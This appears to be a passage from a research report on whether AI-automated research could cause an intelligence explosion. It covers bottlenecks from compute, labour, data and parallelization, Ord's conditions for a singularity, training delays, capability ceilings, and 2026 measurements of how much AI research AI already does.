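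| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2026 | Not yet without outside help: 9% per ECI point, against a threshold of 15% | No date | Possibly only a spurt, or only in narrow capabilities |

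## Bottlenecks and whether inputs can replace one another

The 13% threshold in the model by Davidson and colleagues depends on the assumption that extra machine labour can always make up for a shortage of people. If it cannot, the scarcest input limits research even if the others are plentiful. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI systems doing research would grow rapidly while the compute for experiments stayed fixed, and people might still have to do part of the work.

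### A hundredfold increase in one input

Suppose research has two inputs, compute K and labour L, with equal weights. Economists usually combine them as

F = [½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is research effort and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1, the formula turns into the square root of K · L. In the table, both inputs start at 1, compute stays there, and only labour grows.

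| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 15 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Any value of σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but its height varies greatly with σ. At σ = 0.5, a hundred times as much labour slightly less than doubles research effort. At σ = 0.83, the same increase multiplies it by six, and adding still more labour could raise it by up to another fivefold.

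Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, but finds it unconvincing. Forethought calculates that if σ is 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe is below that limit, but above the limit of 2 for σ = 0.5. Epoch AI, which had raised the objection, knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

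### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that time. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible,

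ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where K is compute for research, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is an estimate of σ.

The slope was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute appear to replace each other easily. This could happen if researchers with little compute choose their experiments more carefully, or test ideas on a small scale first.

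Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. An improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so companies may need experiments close to the size of their leading models. As those models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. A company with ten times as much research compute can run no more of these experiments if its leading model also takes ten times as much compute to train. Better algorithms do not help, because they increase effective compute for research and for training equally. Using this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

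The estimates conflict because one uses the price of raw compute, which fell relative to wages, and the other uses the price of large experiments, which rose. In both, wages took a falling share of spending. If buyers spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting cheaper, they are using it to replace other things, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably cannot do without it.

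A serious weakness of the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant across companies and years, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. It also makes research compute an exact multiple of training compute. Once the calculation controls for training compute, prices can explain only variation in headcount, so a result near zero may reflect the assumption more than the companies' behavior.

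The first estimate is also less certain than it looks. In most of the robustness checks σ was between 1.5 and 2.8, but a different way of calculating the price of compute gave 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar, even though it is below 1, the dividing line in their own theory. With a standard error of 0.10, the true value could be on either side of that line.

To derive the explosion conditions, they suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and that hardware stays fixed. In the notation used here, with γ (gamma) for the weight of compute in research, the conditions are:

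| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | Enough labour can make up for fixed compute |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) · r > 1 | Only labour's part of the research effort grows |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Research effort reaches a ceiling, so ideas must get easier to find |

If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, the middle condition requires r above 3, higher than any of their central estimates. Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without any AI.

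These conditions concern growth that accelerates without end. A σ slightly below 1 rules that out but still allows a large temporary acceleration, as the 32-fold ceiling shows.

Someone who expects compute to be the bottleneck can reply that even clever researchers eventually need to test their ideas at full scale. The best counterargument is that researchers may learn to predict full-scale results from small experiments. If each experiment needs only a thousandth of the usual compute, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many. A single gain of this kind would raise the limit that compute sets on progress, but not remove it. To remove it, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn as much from ever smaller experiments, and we cannot tell from the spending data whether that is possible.

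### Efficiency and capability must both improve

People may be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, uses a task model in which the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed. Enough AI labour can fully replace a person on any task that AI can do, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

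Better technology helps in two ways. Each 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ (mu) percent. If L is the human workforce, X is the AI workforce in equivalent human researchers, and f is the automation share, research effort cannot exceed either of these limits:

- L + X, the total amount of labour.
- L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ)), the most that people could achieve with unlimited AI help on the automated tasks.

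Suppose the AI workforce equals ten human workforces, AI can do 90% of the tasks, and σ is 0.61. The first limit is then 11 times what people achieve alone, and the second is about 370 times. Raising the automation share to 99% lifts the second limit to more than 100,000, but the first stays at 11 because the same AI workforce has more tasks to cover. If efficiency instead rises a thousandfold and the automation share stays at 90%, the first limit rises to about 10,000 and the second stays at 370. Improving only efficiency or only the automation share therefore soon runs into the limit that depends on the other.

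Both limits therefore have to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. The two conditions are

λ · η / β > 1 (efficiency)

λ · μ / [(1 − σ) · β] > 1 (capability)

The left sides are the returns to research, meaning the number of times the AI workforce and the human bottleneck limit, respectively, double when total research effort doubles. The smaller return determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Efficiency gains act like population growth for AI researchers, and without them a fixed population faces ever harder problems.

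### How the estimates come out

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and efficiency about 2.5-fold. The resulting estimate is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on a science test, which implies a 3.2-fold gain each year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Using this estimate alone would raise the returns to 1.36. The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Of the 6,930-fold gain they accounted for between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose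 benefit depends on the scale of training, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. Using that figure alone would put the efficiency returns at about 0.1, which supports the worry that returns to software research will drop once hardware stops growing.

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that an AI system completes half the time. According to METR, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The calculation has three steps:

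1. Better software accounts for about 46% of the growth in the time horizon, and more compute accounts for the rest.
2. The distribution of task lengths implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
3. Software progress alone therefore removes a little over two-thirds of the remaining human-only work each year.

Compared with the growth in research staff, this gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

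The second step is the weakest. The estimate of how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks over one hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, would do the same. Either change alone leaves the returns above the threshold, but both together reduce them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much real research, so AI may take over real work more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

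Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each input.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He warns that the data are too noisy for a precise probability. The more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. No simulations explode in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove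 24%.

The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training new systems or for experiments. Growth that explodes in a simulation could therefore stall in reality if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. Two other omissions tend to make the model understate acceleration. It never allows AI to take over every research task, and it treats judgement better than any human's as only a gain in efficiency. In the AI Futures Project's model, such judgement is a main source of acceleration.

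### How growth can continue with σ below 1

Whitfill and Wu's theory makes an explosion almost impossible when σ is below 1, yet about half of Tadepalli's simulations explode under the same assumption. The results are compatible because the bottleneck is fixed in Whitfill and Wu's theory but can shrink in Tadepalli's simulations.

When σ = 0.5, the human bottleneck limits research effort to L / (1 − f)². If people always do half the tasks, research effort can never be more than four times what they achieve alone. If their share falls to a quarter and then to an eighth, the limit rises to 16 times and then to 64 times.

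The share of human-only tasks also has to fall quickly enough. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that each doubling of the technology halves the pace of progress unless research effort doubles too. If each doubling also removes 20% of the remaining human-only tasks, the limit rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or 1.56, which is less than the doubling needed. If it removes 40%, the limit rises by a factor of 2.8, and progress can accelerate as long as efficiency keeps up. The threshold is about 29%, at which the limit doubles.

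The extended model of Davidson and colleagues gives a matching result for the whole economy. When tasks are hard to replace, automating a fixed share of them is no longer enough, and the outcome depends on how fast automation spreads.

AI can remove the bottleneck from human tasks by taking them over. This does not automatically work for experiments, because a more capable AI can design them in place of a person but cannot replace the chips that run them. Unless AI can learn more from each experiment, the fixed stock of compute remains a bottleneck even after AI has taken over every human task.

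### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones compares an economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for weak links in United States history. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and people improved at their actual rates, private businesses would by their estimate have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. This supports one half of Tadepalli's argument, since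 most growth came from giving machines new tasks, and improving machines at an unchanging set of tasks would have achieved little.

The 87% figure depends on data about which tasks businesses automated and when. Jones and Tonetti got these data by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic".

They also project the history forward with a model in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, so growth speeds up for at least fifty years. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy develop like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

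One objection is that both projections base their pace on past automation, while AI may spread to new tasks much faster than earlier machines did. Tadepalli estimates that software progress removes over two-thirds of the remaining human-only research work each year, which is much faster than past automation. Jones could answer that this estimate comes from tasks with clear goals, and that the last weak links are likely to be tasks that are harder to specify or score. The objection is more convincing for AI research than for the economy, because an AI company can speed up its own research without first automating building sites and hospitals.

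### When training data are scarce

AI systems learn many of their skills from human writing and examples, so a shortage of data could also hold them back. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what happens when AI invents a replacement for the transformer. There would be no human writing about the new design for AI to learn from, as there is for transformers. AI might therefore do worse than human researchers on the techniques it invents, even if it matches them on existing ones.

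AI can generate millions of examples to teach itself a new technique, but this takes time and computing power. Forethought argues that this slows an intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration, because every later technique is delayed in the same way. Suppose successive advances would otherwise take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before.

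The reply works only if the time needed to gather data shrinks along with the rest of the work. If every new technique needed two months of data that AI could not gather any faster, the same advances would take 10, 6, 4 and 3 months, and none could take less than two. Forethought's argument applies better to data that AI can generate on a computer than to data from slow events in the physical world.

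### Dividing research among many minds

Even with enough compute, data and capable AI, a project may not be able to use a million researchers at once. A factory can double its output by doubling its workers and equipment, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing.

The parameter λ already allows for some duplication, but with a fixed λ there is no limit to how much adding researchers can speed up progress. At λ = 0.5, a workforce 10,000 times as large makes progress 100 times as fast, and one a million times as large makes it 1,000 times as fast. Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, finds the lack of a limit implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They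 would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps people or machines divide up research and recombine the results. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and an accurate factory simulator, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Useful research effort equals the available effort or the amount this technology can absorb, whichever is smaller, so the elasticity of substitution between the two is zero.

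If the amount of AI labor that research can absorb grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual condition on r still holds. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the research is improving, an explosion still happens, but later. If it grows just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise forever. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out on fixed inputs.

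Trammell gives two reasons to expect such a limit in AI research. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one faster. A large workforce also has to avoid duplicating work, learn from its own results and combine the separate pieces of work.

Trammell acknowledges that AI researchers have real advantages here. New copies need no years of education, and they can share code and records of experiments immediately, so he expects a large but limited jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. For now, the copies' shared blind spots are a disadvantage. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. With more investment, AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones. Individual AI systems could also develop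 better judgement, which would speed up research without adding to the workforce.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, though he considers past growth rates a poor guide to its timing. He proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The limit would be the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit can rise.

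## Limits on the loop: delays, ceilings and measures of ability

A company running a million AI researchers at once would still have to wait for training runs to finish and new chips to arrive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that such delays largely determine whether growth can reach a mathematical singularity. He first notes that growth can keep accelerating forever without becoming infinite.

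### Acceleration without a singularity

In the growth equation, dA/dt = k · Aᵖ, any p above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Ord replaces the power of A with an arbitrary function:

dA/dt = f(A)

The percentage growth rate is f(A)/A. If it eventually exceeds every fixed level, growth is superexponential, provided that f(A) never falls to zero on the way up. Whether A also becomes infinite at a finite date depends on how long the climb takes. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

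t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, the model has a mathematical singularity at t*. If it is infinite, A grows without bound but is finite at every date. Jafari and colleagues use the same test.

If f(A) = A · log A, with natural logarithms, the proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential. But A does not reach infinity in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A · log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. If A starts at 2 and t counts years, A is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

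Squaring the logarithm is enough to change the outcome. With f(A) = A · (log A)², the integral is 1/log A₀, and A becomes infinite after 1.44 years. Moravec's two equations differed in the same way.

The test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so a finite record cannot show whether a singularity will occur without an assumption about the form of f. Suppose A, a measure of AI, grows at a rate of 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t counts months. A increases about 1,300-fold in the first year but never reaches a singularity.

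In continuous models, only a narrow range of growth rates, such as A · log A, is faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Delays make that range much wider.

### Generation time

AI improves in steps. In each step, a company finds a better method, builds it into a system and then uses that system to look for the next method. Generation time is how long one step takes. Doubling time also depends on how much each step achieves. For example, a loop that doubles A every second and one that quadruples A every two seconds have the same doubling time, but the first has half the generation time.

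A small change to the p = 2 example shows the effect of a fixed generation time. With k = 0.1 per year and a starting level of 1, continuous feedback leads to infinity after ten years. If improvements instead take effect only once a year, each year adds 0.1 · A², where A is the level at the start of that year.

| Years | Continuous feedback | Feedback once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
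| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | no finite value | 6.1 |
| 12 | – | 20 |
| 14 | – | 398 |
| 16 | – | 26 million |

The delay removes the infinity but only postpones the steep rise by several years. The same holds for any loop with a minimum generation time, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

A singularity is possible only if the turns keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when

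T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

The turns of the loop must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. The gains must also shrink slowly enough, if they shrink at all, that their total grows without limit, which he calls the boundlessness condition. Even enormous gains cannot make up for turns that shorten too slowly.

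He illustrates this with two extreme loops. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n of a time unit, say a month, and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. A starts at 1 and grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all within 2.1 months. This loop still produces no singularity, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so only finitely many turns fit into any finite period (about 91,000 in the first year).

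In the other loop, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 months, while the gains add up to infinity, so A becomes infinite after 8.4 years. A month before that date, A has gained only about 461, but the loop has completed about 10²⁰⁰ turns, which is faster than any physical process could run.

The loop with the singularity is therefore far less dramatic than the other until just before the singularity. For people living through the growth, how far it goes before the model breaks down matters more than whether the model contains an infinity.

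### Loops that take seconds, months or years

Ord lists feedback loops of very different lengths. An AI system can redesign its scaffold (the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions) in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, takes months to produce results. A successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and even a factory for existing chips takes years to build.

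The fast loops do not necessarily produce the largest gains. A system could redesign its scaffold millions of times a year, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. That loop would probably fail the boundlessness condition. Each turn of the chip loops can produce larger gains, but these loops fail the Zeno condition unless construction times can shrink towards zero. AI might shorten all these loops considerably, though each probably has a minimum duration.

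A delay also limits growth well short of infinity. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds a continuous model in which an improvement in AI speeds up research only after a delay τ (tau). If the recursive reproduction number, R, is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next, but never faster than

ln(R) / τ

With R = 2 and a delay of six months, the effect can at most double every six months. A company that hires more researchers or buys more computers can approach this limit but not exceed it, unless doing so also raises R or shortens the delay.

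Models without a delay can therefore give dates that are too early. In the illustration by Li and colleagues that reaches infinity after 16.7 months, the third doubling of efficiency takes about 2.3 months. A three-month training run would not finish in that time, so any discovery that requires a new model would come too late to contribute.

### Retraining from scratch

Tom Davidson studied this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median estimate without retraining is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, an AI company also has to halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of training a better one.

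The pace then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay from retraining matters most in the fastest scenarios. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means it doubles after every two.

This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also simulated a more abrupt start. When AI takes over the research in that simulation, software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025, but the latest training run was still long. The table shows how many months the simulation takes to reach infinity.

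| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining roughly doubles the wait if the first training run lasts 30 days, and more than triples it if the run lasts 100. Davidson concludes that an explosion starting with 100-day runs is unlikely to finish within ten months. Some improvements, such as more efficient ways to run a model or better tools for it, need no retraining and could make progress faster than in the simulation.

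Neither calculation includes a minimum training time. In the simulation, half the compute retrains the model continuously, and better algorithms can speed this up without limit. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum, which would end the approach to infinity. Davidson's argument that retraining does not prevent acceleration holds as long as training times can still fall, but he does not show how far they can fall.

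### Possible ceilings

Growth may also slow because AI runs out of room to improve. Ord distinguishes several ceilings:

- **Training data.** Records of some skills and situations may be missing, so that even a very intelligent system cannot learn them.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible program on the same computer.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
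- **Physical resources.** The solar system has one star, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **Intelligence itself.** A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could still lose an unfair game and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.

Progress could also stall below all of these because of some weakness in the AI that starts the process. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion might end well short of the near-perfect rationality that people who discuss the subject often assume, and that different explosions might end at different levels.

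AI companies now improve their training data by drawing on human experts and on software that people have built. Forethought calls the best data they can get this way the "human-quality ceiling". To pass it, AI would have to produce better examples than any it had learned from. Forethought expects the ceiling to slow progress once but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

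That reply is strongest where a computer can check the answer. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview summary, gives the contrasting example of senior jobs that depend on having lived through crises and business cycles. Many copies of an AI can pool their experience, but none can experience an event that has not happened yet. This limit would hold back AI's use in the wider economy more than its use in software research.

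New inventions can also raise a ceiling. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach, until R falls below 1 and the self-amplifying phase ends. A new architecture or training method can raise that limit and push R back above 1, so progress could come in several bursts.

### From human speed to a plateau

Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to describe how an explosion might unfold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every turn of the loop doubles A. With people doing the research, a turn takes 12 months. As AI takes over, each turn is 25% shorter than the last, until turns reach a minimum of one month.

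| Phase | Time per doubling | Form of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | 12 months | Exponential |
| Growing automation | Falls from 12 months to about 1 | Superexponential |
| Full automation at machine speed | 1 month | Exponential, but much faster |
| Approach to the ceiling | Gets longer again | Slows to a plateau |

Without the minimum, A would reach infinity after 48 months. With it, the superexponential phase lasts nine doublings, or about 44 months, and multiplies A by 512. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, another 21 doublings remain, which multiply A by about two million. Most of the growth in this example therefore happens after the acceleration ends. Even if the last few doublings are slow, the whole climb could take six or seven years, compared with 30 years at human speed.

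The outcome depends on each turn raising A by the same proportion. If each turn of minimum length added only a fixed amount to A, growth would become linear.

How soon a ceiling begins to affect progress can matter as much as its height. In Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress stops accelerating once r falls below 1. If r starts at 1.2, Forethought's median, this happens after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. For a ceiling ten orders of magnitude above the starting level, that is a 46-fold gain.

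This weakens the claim that a tenfold acceleration fits easily below the ceiling. Chan and colleagues' example needs nine doublings to reach that acceleration, with r held constant at 1.39. If r instead declined as in Forethought's model, with a ceiling six orders of magnitude away, acceleration would stop after fewer than six doublings. Forethought admits that this form of decline is very specific and may be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

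Progress could still be very fast, because full automation would speed it up at the start, by a factor of eight in Forethought's median estimate. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These odds assume that AI has already automated the research and that compute does not grow.

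The lowest ceiling that Forethought considers is a millionfold gain in efficiency. Using an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Forethought suggests that even this gain could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

Burtsev's simulations give a similar result with a different model. In them, artificial general intelligence is halfway between today's AI and the ceiling, and superintelligence is 80% of the way up. Without feedback, getting from the first to the second takes 72 years. Weak feedback, which has stopped being self-amplifying by the halfway point, cuts this to about 12 years. The strongest feedback cuts it to less than six months under the same ceiling. The strength of the feedback and the positions of the thresholds are assumptions, so the simulations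 show which transition times are possible under a ceiling, but not how likely they are.

According to 80,000 Hours, Ord thinks that AI research by AI will probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. His paper explains that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the result could be dangerous, because each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace and society would have much less time to respond.

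### What the growing quantity measures

All these results depend on what A stands for. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. Most AI tests measure which tasks a system can do, while the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new ones. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on which of two systems was more intelligent, they would have no agreed way to measure the difference.

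The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure ability. In chess, a steady rise in a player's rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms can turn even superexponential growth into something slower than exponential. If ability is A = e^(t²), its logarithm is t², which grows quadratically.

A mathematical singularity remains after this change of scale, because when a quantity rises without limit, so does its logarithm. But it can disappear on a scale that has a maximum. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

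| Month | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column is a hyperbola that follows the growth equation with p = 2, and the middle column is a straight line, but both describe the same system. In month 10 the system stops making mistakes on these tasks, and nothing else remarkable happens. Ord compares this with the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates.

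METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. It could become infinite if a system completed every task of the kinds in the test, however long. The system might still be unable to learn efficiently from a few examples or have original ideas. Unlimited effective compute would not guarantee these abilities either, especially in fields where nobody can reliably score the results.

Jafari and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity with one standard scale. They divide a system's error on a fixed set of tests by the lowest possible error, and count one unit of progress each time this ratio falls by a factor of e. The ratio cannot fall below 1, so a system whose error is now twice the minimum can gain at most ln 2, or about 0.69 units. This scale therefore rules out the main subject of their paper, a singularity in which capability becomes infinite. If they instead counted one unit each time the difference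 between the error and its minimum fell by a factor of e, capability would become infinite when that difference reached zero.

A combined model must state which tasks its measure of ability covers, whether the scale has a maximum, and how a gain changes the speed or results of the next round of research. Efficiency meets the last requirement fairly easily, because it directly determines the amount of machine labour in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Hours of time horizon or points on a capability index can replace efficiency only with a rule for converting them into research.

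Burtsev's measure is more explicit than most. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen, at fixed prices and a fixed tolerance for error. Steady exponential growth on this scale would mean that costs were falling at an ever faster percentage rate. The measure works for tasks that AI can already do at some price. If no system could do a task at any price at the start, there is no initial cost to compare with, so the measure cannot give the new ability a finite value.

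## What measurements of AI research show

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of how much AI research is already done by machines and how fast AI is improving, both of which had mostly been assumptions in the combined models. Much of this evidence comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what outsiders may see.

### How much of the research AI does

The software argument and the chip technology loop both need machines that can replace human researchers. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. AI's share of the company's approved code had passed 80% by May, up from a few percent in January 2025.

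Two measurements are too few to determine a curve. If the share of research follows a standard S-curve, it reaches 90% around January 2027. If it keeps rising by 5 percentage points a month, it reaches 90% in September 2027. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. All these dates assume that no part of the work remains hard to automate.

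OpenAI has published the running time of its AI agents. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every day a human worked. Running time does not measure research effort, because three days spent on a worthless idea count as much as three days that lead to a discovery. OpenAI also acknowledges that its compute grew over the period and that people still steer the work.

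Tests of research skill give mixed results. Chan and colleagues list cases in which AI systems beat human experts. Systems working alone found better solutions to an AI safety research problem, and in some situations AI systems predicted more accurately which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

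METR has compared the cost of human and machine research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record with up to $10,000 each. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gain. A person would be the better investment for any budget above $3,300, and possibly for some smaller ones. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are probably out of date.

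AI may be better at judging and testing ideas than at having original ones. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable, but that many were not very original. If original ideas matter a lot in research, the automation share f_S could be well below 26%.

Work inside companies is also messier than most tests. Naam points out that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's time horizon predicted.

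### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

For a feedback loop to occur, automation must speed up progress, not just change who does the work. The most detailed evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, compute, staff and code, and interviewed about 15 employees.

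The public part of their case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include unreleased Anthropic models. An earlier Anthropic estimate, made before the newest of these models were available, was 1.7 times.

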